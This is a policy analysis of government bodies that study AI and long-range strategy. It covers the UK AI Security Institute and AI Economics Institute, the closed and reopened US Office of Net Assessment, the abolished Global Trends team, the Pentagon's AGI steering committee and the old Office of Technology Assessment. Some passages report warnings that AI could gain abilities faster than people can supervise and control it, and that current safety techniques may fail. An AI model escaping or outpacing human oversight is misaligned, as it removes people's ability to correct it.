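AISI came closest to giving strategic advice in public on 29 November, when its two directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

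The next day, Burnham read two passages aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. In the second, which contained the main warning, the directors stressed their uncertainty but thought that, if nothing changed, AI could gain new abilities faster than people learned to supervise and control it. Byrne, one of the MPs who questioned him, published a transcript that includes both passages in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The directors also warned in the letter that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). None of these passages contains a request for money, legal powers or new legislation.

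The Straits Times, using a Reuters report, attributed to the letter a statement that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript, this is Burnham's own comment, made after he finished reading the letter's passage on the subject. The directors had just called the prospect highly uncertain, so the misattribution made their warning sound more certain than it was.

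On the same day, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Technical primer*, which explains to general readers a feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research, and the research produces more capable AI. AI agents already write code and run experiments, although people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. If the loop speeds up, new abilities may arrive before anyone has measured them or tested safeguards. AISI also says there are reasons progress might slow.

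Burnham responded by announcing a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also said Britain would seek an international agreement on AI during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He set out four principles for the agreement: people stay in control, developers are open about risks, independent experts can check them, and AI serves the public good. AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami.

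The letter probably did not cause all this. The prime minister received it one day before he spoke. By then he had called the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records, and he had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. He told the committee that his statement drew on conversations with the companies and other leaders as well as AISI's advice. The letter looks more like support for a decision he had nearly made, though AISI may well have influenced that decision earlier and in private.

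The prime minister also seems to decide whether the public hears such advice. The Prime Minister's Office says that Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter. AISI is a directorate of a government department, and it is unclear what its directors could have done if he hadn't wanted the public to read the warning.

### From the Future of Work Unit to AIEI

The government set up an AI and Future of Work Unit within DSIT in January 2026 to track AI's effects on jobs. The unit dealt with trade unions and employers, and arranged to use LinkedIn data on the labour market and changing demand for skills. Less than five months later, on 8 June, AIEI absorbed the unit, its work programme and the LinkedIn agreement.

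The new AI Economics Institute (2026) covers much more than employment. Its job is to collect and analyse evidence about AI's economic effects, and to build models and scenarios of what could follow. The Treasury and DSIT own it jointly, and it makes no policy of its own. It copies AISI's mix of civil servants and specialists hired from outside. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think this mix has helped AISI recruit good technical staff for less than private-sector pay.

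Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, chairs the institute. He and Daron Acemoglu argued in *Power and Progress* (2023) that workers often fail to share in the gains from new technology unless institutions make sure they do. A director and a chief economist run the institute, and its advisory board members come from universities, business and labour market institutions.

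In a prospectus published on the same day, the AI Economics Institute (2026) promises scenarios over "short, medium and long-term horizons" but doesn't say how many years each horizon covers. The scenarios are meant to cover different speeds of adoption and different ways the economy might adjust. The institute points out that existing models rely on untested assumptions about how easily companies can replace workers with AI and how quickly displaced workers find other jobs. It plans to test how much the results change when those assumptions change, and to work with GO-Science, AISI and the Bank of England.

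The list of questions includes the public finances, the division of income between workers and owners of capital, and the British economy's dependence on foreign computing power. If AIEI answers them, it could supply the numbers that the GO-Science scenarios lack. But neither founding document gives a date for a first report or commits the institute to annual reports.

AIEI has kept its government support through a change of prime minister. Burnham took office in July, a month after the institute's launch, and the Treasury gave it more money in October. DSIT had apparently been reorganised by September, when the House of Commons was addressing the AI minister at the Cabinet Office and a "Department for Business, Innovation Science and Trade". However, AISI's website still listed DSIT as its parent department at the end of November.

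### What the companies agreed to provide

AIEI has different arrangements with AI companies than with the businesses that use their products. More than 20 large companies, including BT, Accenture and EDF, have agreed to share data with it on how they use AI at work and how they support their staff. LinkedIn also supplies data.

In a joint statement with the government, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft committed to "close collaboration" and to sharing insights about how people in Britain use AI, partly by building on data and analysis they had already published. The statement doesn't list any datasets, set a timetable or specify what happens if a company withholds information. The government also agreed to form a working group with the four companies to speed up the institute's research.

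This gives the companies some influence over what AIEI can find out. Suppose the institute wants to know whether customer service firms are using AI to help their staff or to replace them. An AI company's usage records could show which tasks its customers have handed over completely, and how quickly the share of such tasks is rising. The company can choose to supply a summary, a sample or nothing. It may have honest reasons for limiting what it shares, such as customers' privacy, but it also has a commercial interest in what the institute concludes. AIEI acknowledges that even complete records from one company would provide only part of the evidence.

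AIEI also has sources that don't depend on what the AI companies choose to disclose. It plans to explore with the tax authority and the Office for National Statistics which of their data it can use. The tax authority's payroll records show whether people in an industry, region or age group are losing jobs or pay, although they don't record occupations. AIEI therefore needs the companies least when it measures what has already happened to workers. It needs them more when it tries to explain the cause, and most when it tries to predict future effects, because changes in how customers use AI should appear in the companies' records before they appear in wages.

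### Who chooses AIEI's questions

The institute's research agenda is to be "shaped by live policy questions". The AI Economics Institute prospectus goes slightly further and ties the agenda to questions arising from the government's policy priorities.

Such a rule makes sense because researchers who choose their own topics may produce work that no minister needs. An institute that helps with this year's decisions is also more likely to get attention when it raises a harder question.

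But the rule fits badly with long-term analysis. Questions usually become live when the consequences are near, which may be too late for slower policies such as tax reform. A government that isn't considering a change to the tax base has no live question about it, even if the change would take ten years to prepare. The rule also makes it easy to leave out unwelcome subjects, such as job losses, because nobody has to ask for a study of them.

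How much this matters depends on who interprets the rule. Johnson could treat the prospectus as his mandate, since its questions about labour, profits and public finances cover most of what a critic would want to ask. His reputation gives him some leverage, because his resignation would embarrass the government. That protection would end when he left, whereas an act of Parliament gives the OBR its freedom to choose its subjects.

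Publication is the other weak point. AIEI will publish "selected analysis" where this supports open debate, but the founding documents don't specify who selects it. If ministers or their officials choose, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether AIEI found little to worry about or published only its more reassuring work. Some confidentiality is reasonable when the analysis concerns a tax change that investors could exploit. A rule that AIEI must publish all its scenarios within a fixed period, with exceptions for sensitive data, would remove most of the doubt, and ministers would keep their right to ask for studies.

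### The October 2026 package

John Healey, the chancellor, announced more than £600 million of AI-related spending a few days before his October Budget. It included £10 million a year to study AI's effect on employment and an additional £23 million over three years for AIEI (Koopman, 2026, *Healey vows AI will not 'leave workers behind' in £600m Budget package*).

The two sums probably overlap, because AIEI is the government's main body for studying AI and jobs, so adding them together could count the same money twice. An extra £23 million over three years is about £7.7 million a year, so £10 million could be the institute's total annual budget if it already had a little over £2 million a year. But Koopman reports the sums separately and doesn't describe one as part of the other.

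On either reading, economic analysis received a small part of the package. The £23 million is less than 4 per cent of £600 million. A new biosecurity programme received £165 million, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and develop countermeasures. Before its own increase, AISI's planned £60 million a year was nearly eight times AIEI's extra £7.7 million and six times the £10 million for research on employment.

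Those ratios don't prove the balance is wrong, because laboratories and model testing need expensive equipment and computing, while a team of economists mainly needs salaries and access to data. It would be better to ask what each body could find out with another £5 million, and whether ministers would use the findings. With that money, AIEI might be able to run a regular survey of employers that didn't depend on companies volunteering.

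### Singapore, Canada and the United States

Other governments have given this work to different kinds of office. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, founded in 2009, is part of the Prime Minister's Office and covers the whole of government, so AI is one subject among many. Its staff write mainly for other officials, but they also publish an occasional collection of essays, *Foresight*, and sets of workshop cards that describe forces of change. Outsiders can learn a fair amount from these about the questions the centre is asking, but much less about its advice to ministers.

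Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight office, has been more willing to say which dangers it considers serious. Its *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024) assessed 35 possible disruptions for likelihood, timing and impact. The ten with the highest combined likelihood and impact included uncontrolled AI and a world in which people can't tell what is true. This ranking helps a minister set priorities in a way that five scenarios without probabilities don't. However, it came from a survey, so it reflects respondents' opinions rather than a detailed study of each danger. In 2025 the office published a separate report on AI and its policy implications.

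The American counterpart to AIEI is the AI Workforce Research Hub. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House released in July 2025, assigned the Labor Department to set it up. The hub was to publish recurring analyses of AI's effect on workers and prepare scenarios for different levels of impact, with help from the federal statistical agencies. This is a firmer written commitment to regular work than AIEI's founding documents contain. The statistical agencies also already survey employers and households, so the hub would depend less on data from AI companies. But as an executive document, the plan could not appropriate money for the hub or stop a later administration from closing it.

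## What have defence and intelligence agencies built, and what was closed?

American defence and intelligence agencies had been studying how the world might look 20 or 30 years ahead for decades when the Trump administration closed two offices that specialised in this work in 2025. These were the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment (ONA) and the intelligence agencies' Strategic Futures Group. The administration brought ONA back about seven months later on a smaller scale. In December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The committee has no budget of its own, and it is unclear whether it has met.

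### The Office of Net Assessment

Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, and James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, agreed to set up ONA in 1973, according to *The Pentagon’s Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), an essay published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The essay's author, Andrew Krepinevich, once worked for ONA. The office's job was to give the defence secretary an independent view of the military competition with the Soviet Union, including how it was changing, where the United States was ahead or behind, and what problems and opportunities might follow.

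Applied to AI, this method would compare the quality of each side's models, how quickly each side can put a new model into service, and how easily an enemy could disable the computers it runs on. Iranian drones and missiles targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during the fighting with Iran in 2026, according to testimony to Congress by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). A country with slightly worse models but better-protected computers might have the advantage in a long war.

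Andrew Marshall, ONA's founding director, led the office until 2015, and his successor, Jim Baker, led it until 2025. Marshall told his staff to be "relentlessly skeptical" of conventional wisdom. The office sent its findings straight to the Pentagon's senior leaders so that the rest of the bureaucracy couldn't block or weaken them. It often chose high-risk subjects that nobody else in the department was likely to study, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report.

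The Office of Net Assessment (ONA) had about a dozen staff and cost $10 million to $20 million a year, out of a Pentagon budget of about $850 billion. With so few staff, it hired think tanks and other contractors to do much of its research. Over the decades it ran thousands of war games, often with think tanks or the armed services.

ONA's best-known work concerns the Soviet Union and China. In the 1990s, most of Washington expected China to settle into the existing international order, but ONA's analysts concluded that China's leaders wanted the means to overturn it. Krepinevich, an admirer of ONA, calls these findings prescient. They are a good example, but he chose them, and a fair test would also count the forecasts that turned out wrong. More recently, ONA championed Air-Sea Battle, a plan for a possible war in which American bombers and submarines would knock out China's long-range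 radar before a larger naval assault.

It is hard to tell how much work ONA did on AI, because many of its studies were secret and some reached only one or two readers.

The office's influence depended heavily on the defence secretary of the day. Donald Rumsfeld relied on Marshall in the early 2000s to develop faster ways of fighting, with precision weapons and better surveillance. When Ashton Carter chose Baker in 2015, he was interested in assessments of near-term threats as well as the traditional long-term studies, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*. ONA was therefore under pressure to look less far ahead by 2015, almost ten years before it closed.

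### Closing and reopening ONA

On 13 March 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed a memo that "disestablished" the Office of Net Assessment (ONA). The memo reassigned the office's civilian staff to other Pentagon jobs, returned its military staff to their services and ordered officials to end every ONA contract. It gave the deputy defence secretary 30 days to produce a plan to rebuild the office in line with Hegseth's priorities. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said this would focus resources on "the most pressing national security challenges" (Bertuca, 2025, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*), but he did not explain how the new mission would differ from the old one.

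Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, had written to Hegseth on 7 February to question whether the Pentagon still needed ONA. He said he remained concerned that it was "not performing its mission for the taxpayer and has engaged in financial waste", and asked for information about the net assessments it had produced since 2007 and its contracts over the previous ten years. After the closure he called the office "wasteful and ineffective".

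Grassley complained that ONA supervised its contracts badly and that it had largely stopped producing net assessments. The Pentagon could have fixed the first problem by putting in stricter auditors and keeping the analysts, but the second, if true, meant ONA was failing at the task it existed for. A list of assessments by year would have largely settled whether it was, but the secrecy that protected ONA's work also kept the public from judging it. Other critics said the office had neglected the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan in favour of distant threats that might never arrive.

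ONA's defenders mostly replied that the timing was bad. Thomas Mahnken, a former Pentagon strategist who runs a defence think tank, said the current period looked "a lot like the Cold War", when the office had helped leaders for decades. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the closure "shortsighted" and said it would weaken preparations for future conflicts. *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), from the Singaporean research school RSIS, similarly warned that a Pentagon focused on short-term priorities would understand Chinese strategy less well and be more likely to miscalculate.

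Mahnken and Reed gave good reasons to have an office like ONA, but Grassley was asking what it had recently produced and for how much. The example of China in the 1990s is too old to answer his question. Air-Sea Battle is more recent, but it was a plan for fighting a war, not a comparison of the two sides. The defenders have a better answer to the complaint about Iraq and Afghanistan, because the Pentagon had many people working on current wars and only about a dozen in ONA. Some of the defenders may have had an interest in the outcome, since Krepinevich had worked for ONA and Mahnken's think tank is the kind of organisation it hired.

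On 24 October 2025 the Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored ONA but downgraded it. The new office has a smaller budget than the old one.

A smaller ONA can still write net assessments. The instruction to match the secretary's priorities may matter more than the office's size, because Marshall's office was most useful when it told secretaries that their priorities were wrong. Hegseth also showed that a defence secretary can dissolve the office in a day by memo, without a vote in Congress, and future directors will know this when they consider sending the secretary unwelcome findings. But formal independence alone would not have given ONA influence, because a secretary who distrusts an office will ignore its work.

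### Global Trends

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the 18 American intelligence agencies. Its National Intelligence Council included the Strategic Futures Group, a long-range forecasting team whose main product was *Global Trends*, a public report that came out about every four years. The first edition, published in the late 1990s, was about the world in 2010. The seventh and last edition covered the period up to 2040.

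*Global Trends* was designed to give each new administration a framework for national security strategy, according to ODNI's website. It was meant to prepare officials and citizens for a range of possible futures rather than to predict one. For *Global Trends 2040*, published in 2021, the analysts examined slow-moving forces such as population, the environment, economics and technology, considered how societies and governments might respond, and set out five scenarios. They expected AI to reach almost every part of daily life by 2040, and discussed its possible effects on jobs, privacy and warfare. They treated AGI as a future possibility. AI was one subject among many, but the horizon was nearly 20 years, far longer than that of the British government's scenarios for 2030.

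Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, abolished the Strategic Futures Group in August 2025 as part of a reorganisation meant to cut ODNI's size by nearly half and save more than $700 million a year. Saving money was probably not the main reason for abolishing the group. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* estimates annual savings of between $7 million and $40 million from cutting each of four other bodies, but gives no figure for the group.

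The fact sheet justifies the closure by saying that "deep state" officials had used the group to push a political agenda. Gabbard's team had reviewed a draft of the next *Global Trends* and concluded that it broke the profession's standards of analysis to promote an agenda contrary to all of the president's national security priorities. ODNI scrapped both the report and the team without identifying the standards or quoting the draft.

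Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that *Global Trends* had ever pursued a political agenda. He called the attack on the analysts' professionalism "basically offensive and wrong", as quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Sullivan wasn't neutral either, because the analysts had done much of the work on the draft while he was in office. Other former officials told the New York Times that the report's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the Trump administration's message supporting fossil fuels.

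Gabbard claims both that the analysts broke professional standards and that their forecast ran against the president's priorities. If they did break those standards, for example by leaving out evidence that didn't suit them, that would be a serious failing and a good reason to rewrite the draft. But conflict with a president's priorities is not evidence of bias. An honest forecast for 2045 could easily conflict with any president's priorities, and forecasts that never did would be of little use. Nobody outside the government can check the first claim without the draft, which only the government has been able to read so far.

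The report's schedule made a clash like this more likely. Analysts did most of the work under one president and published it in the first months of the next term. When the presidency changed parties, the new president received a long public document he had not asked for, from people who had worked for his opponent, when he was most suspicious of them. The schedule had an advantage, since a new administration is still writing its strategy and has the most use for long-term analysis. Publishing mid-term would be less useful to a new president, but it would give the analysts time to earn his team's trust.

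The same schedule will make *Global Trends* hard to revive. Each edition takes months to prepare, so work on a report for the president who takes office in January 2029 would have to begin in 2028, under the administration that abolished *Global Trends*. Otherwise, the new administration would have to hire a team and wait for the results. The National Intelligence Council still exists, and its other analysts could do some long-range work.

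Gabbard has since left. Jay Clayton was director of national intelligence by October 2026, when the White House also put him in charge of its AI policy (DiMolfetta 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). The official who could rebuild the forecasting group now also oversees policy on the technology it would most need to study.

### The order to IARPA

In the same reorganisation, Gabbard told the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, to invest in solutions to "near-term gaps and problems" rather than fund "long-term concepts that may or may not be relevant" to the agencies' work.

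IARPA mostly funds technical research, so the order, unlike the closure of the Strategic Futures Group, did not end a programme of strategic analysis. But IARPA has also funded research on forecasting, including tournaments that tested forecasters' accuracy. Such research rarely solves an agency's immediate problems.

Gabbard's complaint about relevance has some force, since an agency that funds speculative research will waste money on ideas that lead nowhere. But nobody can tell in advance which ideas those are, and if the agencies wait until a gap is obvious before funding research, they will have no solution during the years it takes to develop one. The order sets no budget shares and names no programme to cancel, so its effect depends on how strictly IARPA's managers apply it.

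### The AI Futures Steering Committee

While the executive branch was cutting back its long-range analysis, Congress was asking for more of it on AI. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee at the Pentagon. Section 1535 of the annual defence act, which took effect on 18 December 2025, adopted a version of the proposal and called the body the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee.

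The law names 13 officials as members, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee. The others are the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, the under secretaries for acquisition, research and intelligence, the chief financial officer, and the chief digital and AI officer. The secretary can add representatives from elsewhere in the department. The list omits the under secretary for policy, whose staff work on defence strategy, and the director of ONA.

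The committee has six duties.

| Duty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Write a policy for future systems | How the Pentagon should evaluate, adopt and govern AI more advanced than any that exists, up to and including AGI |
| Forecast the technology | Models, AI agents, brain-inspired computing, chips and infrastructure that could make AGI possible |
| Study adversaries | How rivals' technology, operations and doctrine may develop, including any attempt to build AGI |
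| Assess effects on operations | What advanced AI in military networks would mean for doctrine, training, resources and future commanders |
| Write a strategy for adoption | Ethical and technical limits, people's ability to override AI, measurable goals, and needs for money and staff |
| Prepare defences | Threats from enemies' use of advanced AI, and ways to counter them |

The mandate is broad and, for a law, unusually direct about AGI. It also goes further than strategic analysis, because the members have to write policy as well as inform it. This could make the report less likely to go unread, since the people making the recommendations would also have to carry them out. But they also run the programmes that a sceptical analyst might question. For example, a vice chief of the Air Force is unlikely to conclude that AI will make the Air Force's new aircraft obsolete.

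Congress left AGI undefined. An earlier version of the bill had described it as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks" (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). The committee is therefore free to choose a definition that suits military needs, but it could also choose one so demanding that AGI always looks distant. The law also calls for forecasts over "multiple time horizons" without setting a number of years, so the members could comply without looking past 2030.

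The deputy defence secretary must send Congress a report on the committee's findings by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. Classified findings can go in an annex, and officials can decide how much to classify. The publication rule is still stronger than the one for Britain's AI Economics Institute, which promises only "selected analysis".

### Has the committee met?

The Pentagon had until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee. By 30 June it had published nothing to show whether it had done so or whether the members had met, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (2026, in *The NDAA*). Both are still unclear. The law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either event, so its silence isn't evidence that the committee does not exist.

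Stanley, one of the committee's 13 members, testified to a House subcommittee six weeks after the deadline. In his written statement, he described seven high-priority AI projects, new computing centres and an AI platform with more than 1.2 million users, but did not mention the committee or AGI. The hearing was about science and technology across the department, so a new planning body would have been a natural subject. Still, he doesn't chair the committee, and he may have had nothing to report so soon.

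Funding is a clearer problem, because Section 1535 provides no staff or budget and the committee has to use existing resources. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the members already have full-time jobs and might pass the work to subordinates, who could write a report that satisfies Congress and put off the harder disagreements. ONA had its critics, but it also had a dozen people whose only job was to think about the distant future. The committee's 13 senior officials have more authority than ONA's staff ever had, but much less time for this work.

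The law requires the committee to meet at least once every three months. At that rate, if it started on time, it would have three or four meetings to cover its six subjects before its report was due.

Similar committees have helped the Pentagon make progress on software and autonomous systems, but others have existed mainly to reassure Congress. Basumallik and colleagues argue that the difference usually depends on whether senior people put time into them and whether members of Congress keep asking about them. One senator, the Indiana Republican Jim Banks, wrote to Hegseth on 3 March 2026 to suggest questions for the committee and request a briefing for Senate staff within 60 days. It is unclear whether the Pentagon gave one.

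Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026) reproduces the letter. He asked how large the gap is between American and Chinese AI, and how accurately the Pentagon can measure it. He asked whether AI could become good enough at AI research to set off rapid improvement, whether that could give one country a lasting lead, and how the United States would know if China was close. He also asked how well the United States could detect AI systems running in secret data centres, and whether power use, cooling or chip shipments would reveal them.

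Banks's questions are more precise than those in the law. They are also close to net assessment, because most of them compare one country's position with another's. He acknowledged that answering several of them would require help from the intelligence agencies, which had abolished their own long-range group the previous summer. Developing a new method for finding hidden data centres could also take years of the kind of research that IARPA now has instructions to avoid.

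The committee may also struggle to influence the Pentagon. The department's AI Acceleration Strategy, released in January 2026, tells staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war". It treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend. A new board is to remove obstacles to faster adoption, and a committee instructed to write limits on advanced AI could easily look like one. Kraus raises the same concern about a separate part of the act, which orders the Pentagon to assess its AI models. However, Congress put the committee's limits in a law, while the acceleration strategy is only department policy.

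The section expires on 31 December 2027. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the same act created a team to assess AI models, which lasts until the end of 2030, and a task force on "sandboxes", isolated computing environments in which staff can experiment with AI, which lasts until January 2030. Of the three bodies, the committee is supposed to look furthest ahead, but Congress gave it the shortest term. The committee will have 11 months left after its report. Members could use the time to update their forecasts and turn the recommendations into orders, but the law requires only that they meet quarterly.

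### What the 2027 defence bill would change

Several people tried to use the next defence bill to make AGI a more permanent part of the Pentagon's work. In March 2026, With Honor (2026), a group that supports military veterans in Congress, listed two such proposals among its submissions to the Senate. One would add threats from AGI to the duties of the chief digital and AI officer. The other would add China's progress towards AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military. The second would cost little and would use a report that Congress already receives.

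Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, offered the most ambitious plan. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the chief digital and AI officer. Its staff would run war games about crises that AGI could cause, write plans for responding to them, and look for gaps in the Pentagon's legal powers. They would also study whether the Pentagon should build AGI itself in a single secure project, and how to stop dangerous systems from spreading, drawing on the rules that protect nuclear secrets.

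A separate group of analysts would track AI in China and other rival countries and write a secret assessment at least once a year. Its work would resemble a permanent net assessment of military AI, but with more attention to the rivals than to American weaknesses.

Harrigan's amendment deals with several weaknesses of section 1535. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of fields, including cyberattacks, persuasion, research and improving itself. It requires staff with relevant expertise, annual reports to Congress, and measurable benchmarks, with an explanation for any the Pentagon misses. It has no expiry date. But it doesn't authorise a specific sum. It would also place staff at leading AI laboratories and companies for at least 90 days, which would keep their knowledge current but could bring them closer to firms with a stake in their conclusions.

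Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, proposed a narrower study in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Foushee, 2026). It would require the defence secretary to review the catastrophic and other significant risks of the Pentagon's own use of advanced AI. Foushee was mainly worried about the American military making mistakes with the technology, whereas Harrigan's main concern was its use by enemies.

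On 8 December 2026 the House and Senate each released a version of the bill, with some differences still to settle, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) described its version as negotiated text. Harrigan and Foushee had both asked for their sections to go in the bill's research title, but neither section is in that title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). This suggests that negotiators may have dropped both ideas, though they could have moved them to another part of the bill.

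The research title includes a trial of automated data security for AI systems and a section that would write the Pentagon's Science, Technology, and Innovation Board into permanent law. Most AI proposals in earlier drafts concerned current uses of AI. A House Armed Services subcommittee proposed updating the policy on autonomous systems and creating a framework for rapidly deploying AI models. Other draft provisions covered AI incident reporting, large-scale use of AI agents, and competition among suppliers.

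Congress will have one more chance to extend the committee before it expires. The report is due in January 2027, a few months before members start drafting the 2028 defence bill. They usually finish that bill in December, the month section 1535 expires. If the report is late or thin, the committee's supporters will have little to show their colleagues when they ask for an extension, and the Pentagon may be left with no body legally required to prepare for AGI.

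## What happened when legislatures ran their own technology offices?

The US Congress had its own technology office, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), from 1974 to 1995. A cabinet secretary could not close it by memo, as Hegseth did with ONA, but Congress had to fund it every year, and in 1995 a new Republican majority refused. Supporters have tried to revive it for most of the years since. Meanwhile, Congress has built up a technology team inside its audit body, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Some European parliaments set up offices modeled on OTA. Germany's has kept its funding, but Denmark's lost it.

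### How OTA worked

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) because most of its technical advice came from executive departments, which were also asking it for money. The idea came partly from worry about pollution and other side effects of technology. Opponents who feared a new regulator mocked it as "technology arrestment". Kunkle (1995) recounts in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* that the sponsors responded by stressing that the office would only supply information. In his view, Congress kept such tight control that OTA mostly responded to legislators' requests and never became an independent early-warning system.

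A study began when a committee chair or OTA's board requested it, or when the director proposed it after consulting the board. The board had six members from each party, drawn equally from the two chambers, and the chair alternated between the chambers every two years. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could remove him sooner.

Staff from different disciplines then formed a project team and hired contractors for specialist work. They also recruited an advisory panel of outside experts and interested parties, including people who disagreed with each other. A full study took 18 months to two years, according to *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995), a New York Times report from OTA's last days. The study's report could run to hundreds of pages. It set out several possible policies and the likely consequences of each, but the rules barred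 OTA from recommending one.

OTA also had legal powers to get information. Executive departments had to supply what it asked for, and its board could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, as the Congressional Research Service explains. On paper, this gave it much better access to information than Britain's AISI and AIEI have.

### What OTA produced

OTA published about 750 documents, including full assessments, background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings. In fiscal 1995, its last full year, it had a budget of $21.3 million ($33.4 million in 2019 prices), and Congress capped its staff at 143. Several hundred outsiders, and sometimes as many as 1,500, joined its panels and workshops each year, according to *In Memoriam* (Houghton, 1995). Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who led the campaign to save the office, wrote this tribute the day before it closed.

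Some of the work stayed useful for years. OTA reissued its 1975 report on tanker safety in 1990, after the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska. Houghton also credited OTA's studies from 1985 to 1990 with showing that the collapse of centrally planned economies was inevitable, but this is less impressive because several had already collapsed by 1990.

In 1984 OTA published a study of robots and other programmable machines in American factories. OTA did not expect them to cause much unemployment nationally in the near term, but warned that they could make it worse in the industrial states around the Great Lakes and in the Mid-Atlantic. Manufacturing employment stayed roughly level until 2000, then fell by about a third in ten years. The fall came long after the period the study concentrated on, and economists still disagree about how much of it came from automation and how much from Chinese imports.

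Both parties took years to trust the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). By 1977 its first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office. Board members had their own aides working inside OTA. The board then stopped choosing staff and advisory panels, and a new director prioritized staying out of party disputes. This history comes from *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), an essay from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group that wants Congress to rebuild OTA.

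### The 1995 closure

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994, promising to shrink the federal government. They started with Congress itself, and their leaders soon announced that they would eliminate OTA. They argued mainly that it duplicated other agencies' work, and critics also complained that it was slow and biased.

Ron Packard, the California Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's own budget, told the House that GAO and the Congressional Research Service could "do the same thing as OTA". In the same speech he admitted that OTA had done a good job.

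Charles Bowsher, the head of GAO, said his agency lacked the expertise for most of OTA's high-technology reports, and a director at the Congressional Research Service agreed that her agency could not duplicate OTA's work (Los Angeles Times' *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP*). Both agencies were facing budget cuts and had reason to resist extra duties. But GAO's later record supports their doubts, since it did not publish its first technology assessment until November 2002 and produced only 16 by the end of 2019.

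The complaint that OTA was too slow was fairer. Robert Walker, who chaired the House Science Committee, said some reports came out after Congress had written the legislation they could have influenced. OTA's director, Roger Herdman, admitted this sometimes happened, but said his staff also gave testimony and wrote interim reports during a study. Much of the delay came from the outside review that made the reports trustworthy.

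Accusations of bias went back to at least 1980, when the journalist Donald Lambro complained, in a book quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that OTA's studies always matched Kennedy's views. Critics had a more specific complaint about a 1984 OTA paper in which the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became defence secretary, doubted that President Reagan's proposed shield against ballistic missiles would work. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, and OTA refused. Three outside reviewers supported that decision, but the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence. Heritage accused OTA staff of trying to discredit Reagan's plan, but in the same publication it praised the office's independence and quality controls.

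As with *Global Trends*, a president's dislike of a finding is weak evidence of bias. A better argument for bias is that the choice of subjects could have reflected one party's interests, even if each report was balanced, because Democrats chaired every House committee from OTA's founding until January 1995.

Chuck Grassley, the senator who called ONA wasteful in 2025, was one of OTA's defenders. He had served on its board since 1987 and told colleagues that without an unbiased source Congress would have to rely on organisations "with a stake in keeping alive programs that benefit their interests". He also pointed out that 58 per cent of OTA's staff had doctorates, compared with 4 per cent at GAO (Duffany 2025, *Bring back the OTA*).

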